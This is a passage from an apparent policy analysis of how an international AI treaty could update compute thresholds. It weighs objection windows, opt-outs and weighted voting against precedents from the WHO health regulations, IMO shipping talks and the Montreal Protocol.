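Negotiators who know how long a procedure takes can set a limit that suits the date it becomes binding. For example, if they want the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ FLOP, expect tenfold progress a year and face a 420-day wait, they can adopt a limit of 7 × 10²² FLOP. Amendments can also overlap, so the parties could adopt a lower limit every year even if each one took 420 days to become binding.

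A long delay does harm mainly by making the forecast less reliable. If the parties plan for tenfold progress a year and the true rate is twofold or fiftyfold, a 90-day procedure leaves the threshold about 1.5 times too strict or too loose, and a 420-day procedure leaves it off by a factor of more than six. A limit that adjusts on a fixed schedule has the same weakness. Governments might also resist a number that looks too strict on the day they vote, especially if their companies can point to harmless models it would rule out.

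Developers can still take advantage of the waiting period even if the threshold is set in advance. Once the parties adopt a lower threshold, a company has a strong incentive to finish its largest training runs before the new limit takes effect. Unless the treaty also restricts existing models, those trained during the wait remain legal and available afterwards. A two-month delay gives companies less time to do this than a two-year one.

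A threshold based on training computation would miss some progress, however quickly the parties updated it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods that improve a model's results after training, for example by giving it more computation while it works on an answer. Further training is easier to include, and the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit for it, but a company could still get better results from a legal model by running it for longer. The treaty would therefore need tests of what models can do in use, and those are the rules that become outdated fastest.

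### How fast each kind of rule needs to change

At a rate of tenfold a year, a fixed threshold becomes twice as loose in about 110 days. Twofold is an arbitrary tolerance, but it gives the parties a usable target for updating a threshold in response to evidence. They would have 230 days at threefold a year and only 65 at fiftyfold.

The limit on unmonitored chip clusters becomes outdated for the same reason. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that as training becomes more efficient, small unmonitored clusters become enough to train dangerous models. Sixteen H100s need two years to match a training run at the ban level, but after 220 days of tenfold-a-year progress, they would need only six months. If efficiency improved until a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, limits on computation would probably stop working.

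The table gives rough targets for the time between a finished proposal and a binding rule, including any notice before the vote.

| Rule | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | 1 to 3 months | METR's task set lasted 99 days before its strongest results became unreliable |
| Lists of banned research | 1 to 3 months | A new method stays legal until the list changes |
| Whitelists of permitted techniques | Up to 1 year | Delay mainly costs industry |
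| Compute thresholds | About 110 days | The threshold becomes twice as loose in that time at Ho's best guess |
| Size of unmonitored clusters | About 7 months | Efficiency gains cut the time needed for a secret training run from two years to six months |
| Inspection methods | 1 to 2 years | Inspectors need time to test and install new equipment |

A year is therefore too long for the first two rules and for a threshold revised as evidence changes. It could work for a threshold set in advance, if governments accepted that the number might be five times too strict or too loose. A year is reasonable for whitelists and inspection methods, and a shorter deadline could force parties to approve techniques or equipment that nobody had properly tested.

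Only the anti-doping convention's timetable in the first table is clearly short enough for the rules that change fastest. CITES also has a 90-day period after a decision, but it requires 150 days' notice beforehand, for a total of 240 days, and a proposal that misses one conference may wait years for the next. An AI treaty that copied the 90-day period would also need a way to vote between conferences and a technical body that kept new tests ready.

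## Do shorter objection windows work? Evidence from the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on preventing and responding to the international spread of disease. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) amend them by an opt-out procedure at the yearly World Health Assembly. In 2022 the Assembly cut the time parties have to object to an amendment from 18 months to 10, and the time before it takes effect from 24 months to 12. In 2024 the Assembly adopted the first amendments subject to these shorter periods, and eleven governments rejected them.

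### From six months to ten

The United States proposed shortening the objection window as part of a wider reform after the COVID-19 pandemic. Its text, which WHO (2022) sent to all parties on 20 January 2022, gave states six months to reject an amendment, after which the amendment became binding. It would also have changed a dozen other articles, mostly on reporting outbreaks and declaring emergencies. The Assembly could agree only on a shorter timetable.

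Australia, Colombia, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the proposal, according to Health Policy Watch's *US ‘Hopeful’ on Reaching Consensus on Reform of International Health Regulations*. A week before the vote, the Council of the EU (2022) had adopted a common position in favour of changing Article 59, which sets the deadlines.

The 47-member Africa Group resisted because it wanted governments to negotiate all the reforms later as a "holistic package". One African delegate told VOA, an American broadcaster, that "they are going too quickly". The group may also have had a tactical reason to wait. Many developing countries wanted the Regulations to improve access to medicines and funding, and agreeing to the faster timetable would have given the sponsors what they wanted before bargaining on those issues began.

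The sponsors made some concessions. Fletcher (2022) reports in *Assembly Approves Process to Update International Health Regulations on Pandemic Response* that the objection window grew from nine months in a late draft to ten in the final text. States also got up to twelve months, instead of six, to implement new amendments. A senior American official told Fletcher that the coming reforms would be hard to implement "not only in the executive branch, but legislative branches of governments". Three years later, legislatures were the most common reason for rejecting those reforms.

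### Two timetables for one set of rules

The World Health Assembly adopted the shorter objection window by consensus on 28 May 2022, but this change was itself an amendment and had to go through the old procedure. WHO notified governments on 31 May 2022, giving them until 1 December 2023 to object before the amendment was due to take effect on 31 May 2024 (WHO 2022). Shortening the window therefore took 28 months from the American proposal. Negotiators who accept a slow procedure in an AI treaty, hoping to speed it up later, could face a similar wait.

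Four states rejected the cut, each in a letter that WHO has published:

- Iran gave no reason.
- The Netherlands could not complete its constitutional procedures within the 18 months.
- New Zealand wanted more time to consider the change. The New Zealand Ministry of Health explains that the government planned to put it through a "national interest test".
- Slovakia objected to the shorter period itself. Its government feared that some of the reforms then under negotiation would conflict with the Slovak constitution, and it wanted time to examine them.

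None of the four states had withdrawn its rejection by September 2025, when WHO published an updated text of the Regulations. They therefore kept the longer periods, and the 2024 amendments ran on one timetable for them and another for the other states.

| Step | Most parties | Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly adopts the amendments | 1 June 2024 | 1 June 2024 |
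| WHO notifies the parties | 19 September 2024 | 19 September 2024 |
| Last day to reject or make a reservation | 19 July 2025 | 19 March 2026 |
| Amendments take effect for parties that have not rejected them | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2026 |
| Days from adoption to entry into force | 475 | 840 |

New Zealand planned to use the extra time. Its Ministry of Health said the amendments would go through Cabinet approval, a national interest analysis and an examination by parliament.

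Both calendars for the 2024 amendments started 110 days after the Assembly's vote, because the periods run from WHO's notification. In 2022 WHO sent the notification three days after adoption, but that amendment dealt only with the timetable. The 2024 package changed 30 articles and six annexes and added two new articles, all in six official languages.

A gap like this would weaken an AI limit. With tenfold progress a year, a compute threshold would become twice as loose in those 110 days. It would be 20 times looser by the end of the full 475 days, and 200 times looser by the end of the old calendar.

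Negotiation took longer than the legal waiting periods. Governments began the wider reform in May 2022 and hoped to have new rules in force by May 2025. The rules took effect in September 2025, about 40 months after the reform began. Under the old timetable the process would have taken 52 months, so halving the entry-into-force lag shortened it by less than a quarter.

### Who rejected the 2024 amendments

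The table lists every rejection in WHO's September 2025 text, in order of arrival.

| State | WHO received it | Reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 21 February 2025 | Parliament had not yet approved the amendments |
| Israel | 4 July 2025 | "Current circumstances" |
| Canada | 8 July 2025 | Domestic treaty process unfinished |
| Czech Republic | 14 July 2025 | Constitutional requirements not yet met |
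| Germany | 14 July 2025 | Legislation unfinished |
| Philippines | 15 July 2025 | Domestic legal requirements not yet met |
| Austria | 17 July 2025 | Parliament had not yet approved the amendments |
| United States | 17 July 2025 | None |
| Argentina | 18 July 2025 | Legal, institutional and budgetary implications |
| Italy | 18 July 2025 | None |
| Brazil | 19 July 2025 | Congress had not yet approved the amendments |

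Seven of the eleven governments rejected the amendments because they had not finished their domestic procedures, though several of them supported the changes. Brazil promised to seek quick approval from its Congress, and Austria called its rejection preliminary. A state can withdraw its rejection at any time. If the amendments are already in force for other parties, they bind that state as soon as WHO receives the withdrawal.

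Two parties accepted the package with reservations. Switzerland made one about a duty to address misinformation and disinformation, citing freedom of expression. The Holy See, which joined on behalf of Vatican City, made one about a new financing mechanism and another about how to settle disputes with WHO.

A government with a narrow complaint about a package of amendments may find it easier to reject the whole package than to secure a reservation. The other parties have three months to object to a reservation, and if a third of them do, the Assembly can eventually refuse it. A full rejection needs no one's agreement. An AI treaty that bundled several annex changes together could create the same incentive to reject everything.

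Eight more states accepted the amendments but declared that they needed more time to change their national laws: Croatia, Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and South Africa. The Regulations allow them up to twelve months after entry into force. This option probably prevented some rejections, but it only helps governments that can legally accept an amendment before their laws are ready, which Germany and the Czech Republic told WHO they could not do. Another year of delay would also defeat much of the purpose of updating a compute threshold quickly.

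EU members had particular trouble with the deadline, although the EU had supported shortening the window. Five of the 27 rejected the amendments and seven asked for more time. The Council of the EU did not formally invite member states to accept the amendments until 26 May 2025, 54 days before the window closed. Hungary told WHO that this left too little time for its own legislation.

### The American rejection

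The United States had a new government and was leaving WHO when it rejected the amendments. The amendments would still have bound it if it had not objected, because a state can be a party to the Regulations without belonging to WHO. Rubio and Kennedy (2026) announced the completed withdrawal in *Termination of U.S. Membership in the World Health Organization* on 22 January 2026.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio explained the rejection in a joint statement on the website of HHS, the US health department. They wanted to "prevent international bureaucrats from shaping U.S. domestic policies", and they described the amendments as a risk of "unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy". They also made more specific complaints:

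- Governments had developed the amendments "without adequate public input".
- The wording was "vague and broad".
- The new duties on public health information could stifle scientific debate.
- The amendments would "compel countries to adopt digital health documents".
- They did not deal with WHO's susceptibility to political influence, most notably from China.

HHS went further in its press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), saying the amendments would give WHO "the ability to order global lockdowns".

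WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, regretted the US rejection and said it rested on "inaccuracies" (Cullinan, 2025, *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats is Based on 'Inaccuracies'*). The text of the Regulations supports Tedros on the two most concrete claims. The Director-General can recommend health measures in an emergency, but the Regulations define these recommendations as non-binding advice. The amended annex on vaccination certificates still has rules for paper certificates, so states do not have to adopt digital ones.

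The other complaints are harder to dismiss. The amendments did add a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General declares. Switzerland shared the concern about free expression, but it entered a reservation to the passages on misinformation and accepted the rest. Reading the amendments cannot settle whether WHO is too open to Chinese influence, because that is a political judgement.

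In January 2022, the United States proposed a six-month window and stronger international powers. Its proposal would have let the Director-General issue a new kind of alert below the level of a full emergency, set up a committee to monitor whether states complied, and given governments only 48 hours to accept or refuse WHO's help with an outbreak. Three years later, under the next president, the United States rejected a milder package as rushed and intrusive.

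The length of the window mattered here because Donald Trump took office in January 2025, four months after WHO sent its notification. If WHO had notified the parties within three days of adoption, as it did in 2022, a six-month window would have closed in early December 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. A ten-month window would have stayed open until April 2025.

New governments in New Zealand and Slovakia sent their letters rejecting the 2022 cut in the last three days of the 18-month window. A longer window gives parliaments more time to approve an amendment, but the government that negotiated it is also more likely to be voted out before the window closes. Supporters of a short window may see avoiding this as an advantage, while defenders of explicit consent would say that a newly elected government should be free to refuse.

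### Did the shorter window cause more rejections?

The Assembly has amended the current Regulations three times, and the number of rejections has risen each time.

| Amendments | Main subject | Objection window | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | How long a yellow fever vaccination remains valid | 18 months | 0 |
| 2022 | The timetable for future amendments | 18 months | 4 |
| 2024 | Emergency powers, access to health products, funding and national duties | 10 months for most parties | 11 |

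The shorter window may explain part of the last increase. Six governments with the ten-month window (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany and the Philippines) rejected the 2024 amendments because they hadn't finished their domestic procedures. With eight more months, some of them would probably have finished in time. Israel might have been in the same position, since its letter mentioned only current circumstances and left open the possibility of accepting later.

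The Netherlands had the full 18 months for both the 2022 and the 2024 amendments, and both times it told WHO that this would not be enough, so some of the other six might have missed the later deadline too.

The amendments differed in subject matter as well as in the length of the objection window, so the totals are hard to compare. Governments have little reason to dispute a rule about vaccination certificates, whereas the 2024 package followed a pandemic that had made WHO a target in domestic politics. Some governments also had doubts before the window opened. Third World Network reports that Slovakia dissociated itself from the package on the day of its adoption, and that Argentina, Iran, Switzerland and the Holy See announced that they would review it at home.

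Comparing the two groups of parties does not solve the problem. Four states kept the longer calendar by rejecting the cut, at least three of them because they wanted more time or had slow procedures. They were therefore more likely than other states to have trouble with the next amendment, whatever the deadline.

There is better evidence that the shorter window made governments decide sooner. All ten rejections made under the ten-month window reached WHO in the final 16 days, which suggests that governments work to their deadline. The British government had warned at the Assembly that the decision would fall to whoever won the coming election. The new government finished its review within the ten months and accepted all the amendments, according to a written statement in the UK Parliament.

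Under the faster timetable, the new rules also bound around 180 of the 196 parties in September 2025, a year earlier than the old timetable would have allowed. Even a government that rejected the package for lack of time would have been bound sooner than under the old timetable if it withdrew its rejection before September 2026.

In the meantime, parties were following different versions of the Regulations. If the Director-General had declared a pandemic emergency, for example, it would have been unclear what the declaration meant for states that had never accepted that category. The amendments also created a committee of all parties to oversee implementation, and it was unclear whether states that had rejected the amendments could take part.

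The main difficulty for AI is that even the shortened timetable is far too slow for updating evaluation methods and lists of banned research, and the health case provides no direct evidence about windows of three months or less. If ten months was too little for the legislatures of Germany, Canada and Brazil, three months would be too little for many more, and governments that supported an amendment might routinely reject it to protect their parliaments' rights. A 45-day window works for the anti-doping convention, but its yearly list seldom requires a parliament to approve anything new. An AI treaty could use a similar window only if most legislatures authorised their governments in advance to accept changes to the annex.

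## Would the leading AI states opt out?

Suppose the United States and China both belong to the invented treaty when its parties vote to cut the compute threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. If only one of them opts out, its companies can use ten times as much compute in a training run as their rivals.

That would be a large advantage. At Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year, the state on the lower limit would trail by about a year. The gap would be about two years at threefold progress and about seven months at fiftyfold. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. At the tenfold rate, a Chinese opt-out could therefore eliminate the American lead, and an American one could more than double it.

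### The incentive in a two-state example

If both states accept the new threshold, each scores zero. A state that gains a lead adds 3 to its score, and the other loses 3. Training under the old limit also creates extra danger, and both states lose 2 because an accident in either country could harm both. The danger is the same whether one state opts out or both do. In each cell below, the American score comes first.

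| | China accepts | China opts out |
|---|---|---|
| United States accepts | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| United States opts out | 1, −5 | −2, −2 |

The United States does better by opting out whether China accepts (1 instead of 0) or opts out (−2 instead of −5). China faces the same choice, so both opt out and get −2, although each would get 0 if both accepted. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Helfer sees in environmental treaties.

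Now suppose both governments fear the danger more than they value the lead, and score it at 5 instead of 2.

| | China accepts | China opts out |
|---|---|---|
| United States accepts | 0, 0 | −8, −2 |
| United States opts out | −2, −8 | −5, −5 |

Opting out alone now makes a state worse off, so each will accept if it expects the other to. But if one opts out, the other does better by opting out too, because the danger exists either way and accepting would also leave it behind. This is an assurance game, and the result depends on trust. With these numbers, a government should accept if it thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that the other will. That threshold is the value of the lead divided by the harm from the danger, or 3/5. If the harm were 30, a 10 per cent chance would be enough.

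An opt-out procedure makes this trust harder to build, because a party can object at any time until the objection window closes. A government could promise to accept and then object on the last day, leaving its rival no time to respond. Under the ten-month window for health rules, every rejection arrived in the final 16 days. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by giving the other parties a few more weeks to object after a late objection.

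### If one opt-out releases the others

A treaty could go further and release both leading AI states from the new threshold if either opts out. Neither could then gain a lead by opting out. Even in the first example, an opt-out would return both states to the old limit, where each scores −2, so neither would benefit.

The drawback is that one determined government could keep both states on the old limit, so the individual opt-out would work much like a blocking objection among the states that matter most.

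The release may also fail if the two states start from unequal positions. Suppose the United States has more chips and expects a lead worth 3 if both states stay under the old threshold, but expects the new threshold to erase that lead. Keeping the old threshold is then worth 1 to the United States, even after subtracting the danger, so it would opt out despite the release. A tight training limit could well erase such a lead, because it restricts the state with the most computing power the most.

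The numbers in these examples are invented, and governments would not agree on the real ones. The incentive to opt out also differs between rules. Opting out of a lower compute threshold or a longer list of banned research could give a state a lead, while opting out of new safety tests would mainly save companies time and embarrassment.

### Opting in under the Stockholm Convention

Some large countries have avoided opt-out rules by choosing a different procedure when they joined a treaty. The Stockholm Convention's opt-out rule normally covers additions to its list of banned or restricted pollutants. But a state could declare on joining that additions would bind it only if it ratified them, and Australia, China and India did so.

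According to the 2023 survey of environmental treaties, the parties had added 20 substances to the original 12. Australia had accepted none of the 20, India eight and China 11. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

These figures do not show how many of the additions each government opposed, because a party that has chosen to opt in counts as refusing each addition until it accepts it. Still, if an AI treaty offered this choice, the leading AI states would probably exempt themselves from its opt-out rule when they joined, and they would never have to explain an objection.

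The survey also compared treaties by how unequal their parties were in power, measured by national income. The median inequality score was 0.23 for treaties with amendment rules and 0.30 for those without. When unequal parties did agree on amendment rules, the rules tended to protect each state's consent more strongly. The survey's explanation is that powerful states get more from bargaining case by case than from a procedure that could change their duties without their agreement.

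The difference is modest, and the two groups overlap heavily. National income is also a crude measure for AI, where computing power matters more. But a worldwide AI treaty would join two states that hold most of the advanced chips with dozens that hold very few, and the survey found stronger protection for consent in treaties with unequal members. The mutual veto that Scher and colleagues give the United States and China fits this pattern.

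### The fight over shipping's Net-Zero Framework

The clearest recent case of a powerful state confronting an opt-out rule comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Its Net-Zero Framework would set a global standard for emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that fail to meet it. The IMO drafted the framework as an amendment to an annex of MARPOL, the ship pollution convention.

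Adopting an amendment requires a two-thirds majority of the annex's parties present and voting. According to IMO, the annex has 108 parties. As with the explosives treaty, a party can opt out of an adopted amendment, and enough objections block it for everyone. Blocking it takes objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise the amendment usually takes effect 16 months after adoption.

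An IMO committee approved the draft framework in April 2025, at a meeting the United States did not attend, and planned to adopt it in October. Over the summer, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues said in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* that President Trump would not accept environmental agreements that unfairly burdened the country. Days before the October meeting, the United States threatened to punish countries that voted for the framework, AFP reported in *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax* (2025). The possible measures included visa restrictions, according to *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (Mcarthur, 2025). During the meeting, Trump wrote that the United States "will not adhere to it in any way" (quoted by DieselNet).

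On the second day, the United States asked the committee to use explicit acceptance instead. Two-thirds of the parties, or 72 of the 108, would have had to accept the framework in writing before it took effect. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* describes the argument that followed. The American delegation called tacit acceptance a tactic to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal". Denmark, Canada, Australia, Kenya and the EU states led a majority that wanted to keep it, and Brazil said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". China, which had voted on the framework's side the day before, now appeared to favour explicit acceptance.

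The American argument had some substance. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipowners' association, notes that parties routinely amend MARPOL by tacit acceptance, but that the framework was an unusual change. It would have created a large fund, which several states thought went beyond the convention's scope. But the framework's text contained fixed dates that assumed the usual 16 months, so under explicit acceptance some duties might have started before the amendment that created them was in force.

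The committee never voted on which procedure to use. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. China and India voted to postpone, while Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus, which had supported the framework in April, abstained, according to CIMAC's *extraordinary imo mepc meeting fails to adopt net zero framework*. Bureau Veritas' *Marine environment protection committee* reports that the dispute over acceptance made the divide among delegates clear.

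The American position barely changed over the next year. In November 2026 Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, said the framework "cannot be adopted, will never be enforced", according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026). She put its cost at $53 billion to $265 billion a year. Informal reports in Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026) suggest that Washington would consider a replacement starting in 2029 if it had no carbon tax and no IMO-run fund. Washington could still use the countermeasures it had threatened.

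The committee finished its latest session on 4 December 2026 without voting on adoption, but governments agreed on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and the first compliance period would start in January 2030, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) calls the outline weaker than the original and lists China among the many countries that still back the framework. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the delay.

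### What the shipping case implies for AI

The United States delayed the framework by at least two years without lodging an objection, because states can object under an opt-out procedure only after adoption. Only 49 of the 106 votes cast on the adjournment were against it, so the framework might not have reached a two-thirds majority anyway. An AI treaty with an excellent opt-out rule would have the same weakness if a leading AI state could persuade or frighten enough governments into postponing the vote.

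As a party to the annex, the United States could have let the amendment pass and exempted itself by objecting. This would not have helped it much, because most American imports arrive on foreign ships, whose owners would have had to follow the new rules and would have passed on the cost. To avoid that cost, the United States had to block the amendment for everyone.

An AI company trains its models in its home country, so that country's opt-out would free it from almost all of the new requirement. A leading AI state might even want the amendment to pass, because its own companies would gain most if everyone else obeyed. It would have less reason to oppose the amendment than the United States had at the IMO, and more reason to opt out afterwards. But if the treaty tied access to chips or foreign markets to accepting each update, opting out would mean losing that access, and leading AI states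 would probably try to defeat the amendment instead.

MARPOL lets the body adopting an amendment choose explicit acceptance, which in this case gave opponents a procedural question to raise at the last moment. An AI treaty could remove that choice by requiring the opt-out procedure for all changes to its technical annex. Opponents could still argue that a particular change belonged in the main text.

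China's conduct is harder to interpret. It voted to postpone the framework but still supports its aims and content. Under the Stockholm Convention, it has accepted more than half of the new substances, each by a separate decision. On this limited evidence, China may be more willing to accept tighter rules than to have its silence treated as consent.

### What Washington and Beijing say about AI rules

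Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States and China did not. According to the text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The call sets no common limits, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth.

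After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

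The Trump-Xi summit produced no binding AI agreement. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes Trump as intending to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main safeguard. Xi Jinping called for AI to stay "under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither side explained how this would work.

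These positions make a treaty with compute thresholds unlikely soon. They are weaker evidence of how either state would act after joining one, because a government that joined would already have decided that the danger was serious. Finke similarly assumes that states willing to negotiate such limits would probably see AI as comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. In the two-state example, that belief moves the players from the first table to the second.

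The conviction would also have to outlast changes of government, which American support for reforming the health rules did not. If a treaty needed a new threshold every year, each new American administration could object to the thresholds proposed during its term.

### Leaving instead of opting out

Supporters of individual opt-outs reply that leaving the treaty is worse, because a state that opts out must still obey the old limit and the rest of the treaty, while a state that withdraws is bound by neither.

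Finke's paper is about how agreements to limit frontier AI should end or loosen, and much of its reasoning applies here. Finke assumes that the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Governments are also likely to change their views on AI more often than on most other subjects. Finke therefore expects states to prefer an agreement they can leave, and warns that they are more likely to violate one that preserves too little of their sovereignty.

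Omitting a withdrawal clause would not solve this. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to it. But a legal bar does little to stop a determined government from leaving. North Korea has nuclear weapons even though the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as legitimate.

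Finke recommends letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The figure is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so a longer notice period could keep a signatory bound by the agreement while the outsider caught up. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods across 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

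This notice period is also shorter than the six-month objection window in the ozone convention. If an AI treaty combined the two periods and banned opt-outs, a state that lost a vote on a new threshold could give notice of withdrawal that day and leave two months before the threshold bound it. Under the twelve months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the state would have to obey the threshold for about half a year before it could leave.

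Whether banning opt-outs helps depends on how much a state would lose by leaving the treaty. In the first example, a state gains 1 by opting out while its rival accepts. If leaving the treaty doubles both the lead, to 6, and the danger, to 4, the state gains 2, minus whatever it loses in reputation, trade and access to chips.

| Cost of leaving | If the treaty allows opt-outs | If the treaty bans opt-outs |
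|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | The state leaves | The state leaves |
| Between 1 and 2 | The state opts out | The state leaves |
| Above 2 | The state opts out | The state accepts the new threshold |

In the middle row, the ban backfires. The rival's score falls from −5 to −10 because it now faces a competitor with no limit. In the bottom row, the ban achieves what its supporters want, and a small state that depends on imported chips probably belongs in this row. The United States could be in any row, given its willingness to leave the intermediate-range missile treaty and the World Health Organization. China's position would depend heavily on whether membership gave it chips it could not otherwise buy.

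The argument that opting out is the milder choice also weakens with each update. Suppose methods improve tenfold a year, the parties cut the threshold tenfold each year to keep up, and one leading AI state objects every time. After three years, its companies would be allowed to use a thousand times as much computation as companies in the other member states. Its old limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow models that would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP at the start, more than the estimated size of the largest training runs in early 2026. The threshold would hardly restrain the state, even though it would still be a member.

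Drafters could make each objection lapse after a year unless the government renewed it. The other parties would then have a yearly occasion to press for acceptance, and a new government could let its predecessor's objection expire without ratifying anything. A government that valued its lead would still renew the objection, which would require only another letter.

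## Can weighted rules keep the leading states in?

If the United States and China both opt out of a lower compute threshold, the change achieves little, even if the other 58 parties to the invented treaty accept it. Supporters of weighted rules, which count some states more than others, therefore argue that the leading AI states should have more say over whether a change goes ahead. In exchange, those states could give up the right to opt out afterwards. Maritime treaties such as MARPOL use a weighted rule for objections, based on shipping tonnage.

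The ozone treaties are a closer precedent. The 1985 convention lets parties opt out of annex changes, but the Montreal Protocol, which added binding limits in 1987, has a stricter procedure for tightening them.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Treaty Series, 1990) set falling limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols. Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust such limits. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting, where the parties first seek consensus and vote if they cannot reach it. An approved adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, with no right to opt out. It takes effect six months after the depositary sends notice, unless the decision sets another date.

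Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. A heavy consumer could therefore make a proposal harder to pass by not attending.

At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties agreed to drop the consumption test, which had favoured rich countries because they consumed the most. Under UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), an adjustment still needs two-thirds of the votes overall, but also a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting, so either group can block it. The developing group consists of countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person per year.

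At the same meeting, the parties adopted the first adjustments, which replaced the 1987 requirement to halve CFC consumption from July 1998 with a complete phase-out by 2000. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the new limits took effect on 7 March 1991, 251 days after their adoption. A later set, adopted on 7 December 1995, bound all parties after 242 days, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Counting the notice before the meeting, the procedure takes about fourteen months, compared with the target of about 110 days for a compute threshold.

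Adjustments apply only to chemicals that the Protocol already covers. The London meeting used a separate amendment, which needed ratification, to add carbon tetrachloride and other substances. Parties also had to stop importing listed products containing CFCs from non-members, and the Protocol used the convention's opt-out rule for those lists. A government could therefore object to a product list that included refrigerators, but not to a cut in CFCs.

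### Why it suited ozone

Governments could calculate the original weights from figures they already had to report. The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and each party must send the secretariat its data within nine months of the end of the year. Expert panels review the science, technology and economics at least every four years, so a proposal to tighten a limit starts from a shared assessment.

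A state that left would also lose trade in the controlled chemicals. Parties had to ban imports of them from non-members, and the London Amendment extended the bans to exports. The amendment also treated a state as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it had not accepted. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, the promise of a fund to cover their agreed extra costs.

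An AI treaty could copy the reporting and the fund more easily than the pressure on members to stay. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a company that wants to build the most capable model has no obvious substitute for a large training run. A ban on selling chips to non-members would hurt most importing countries, but it is hard to imagine the other parties enforcing one against the United States.

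### A treaty with twelve states

Suppose a treaty has twelve parties. State A has 60 per cent of the parties' combined AI computing power, State B has 20 per cent and ten small states have 2 per cent each. The parties have voted for a lower compute threshold, and silence counts as acceptance. The table shows which states could still block the change under five rules.

| Rule | Can A block alone? | Can B block alone? | Can the ten small states block without A or B? |
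|---|---|---|---|
| One objection blocks | Yes | Yes | Yes, any one of them |
| A third of the states block | No | No | Yes, any four |
| States with 50% of computing power block | Yes | No | No |
| States with 25% of computing power block | Yes | No, it needs three small states | No |
| A, B and two-thirds of all states must accept | Yes | Yes | Yes, any five |

The rule that counts only states protects the leading states least. Defeating the change takes four objections, so four small states with 8 per cent of the computing power between them can do it, but A and B, with 80 per cent, cannot do it alone.

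Under the 50 per cent rule, A can block alone, but B cannot block without A even if all ten small states join it. B's 20 per cent therefore gives it no more blocking power than a small state's 2 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 25 per cent helps B a little, since it could then block with any three small states.

Only the single-objection rule and the last rule let each leader block an amendment alone. The 1990 ozone formula would produce the last rule if A and B formed one group and the small states the other. A majority in each group would then require both leaders and six of the ten small states, for a total of eight, or two-thirds of the twelve.

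### What the rules would do with real shares

The actual distribution is even more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new computing power was 78 per cent, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

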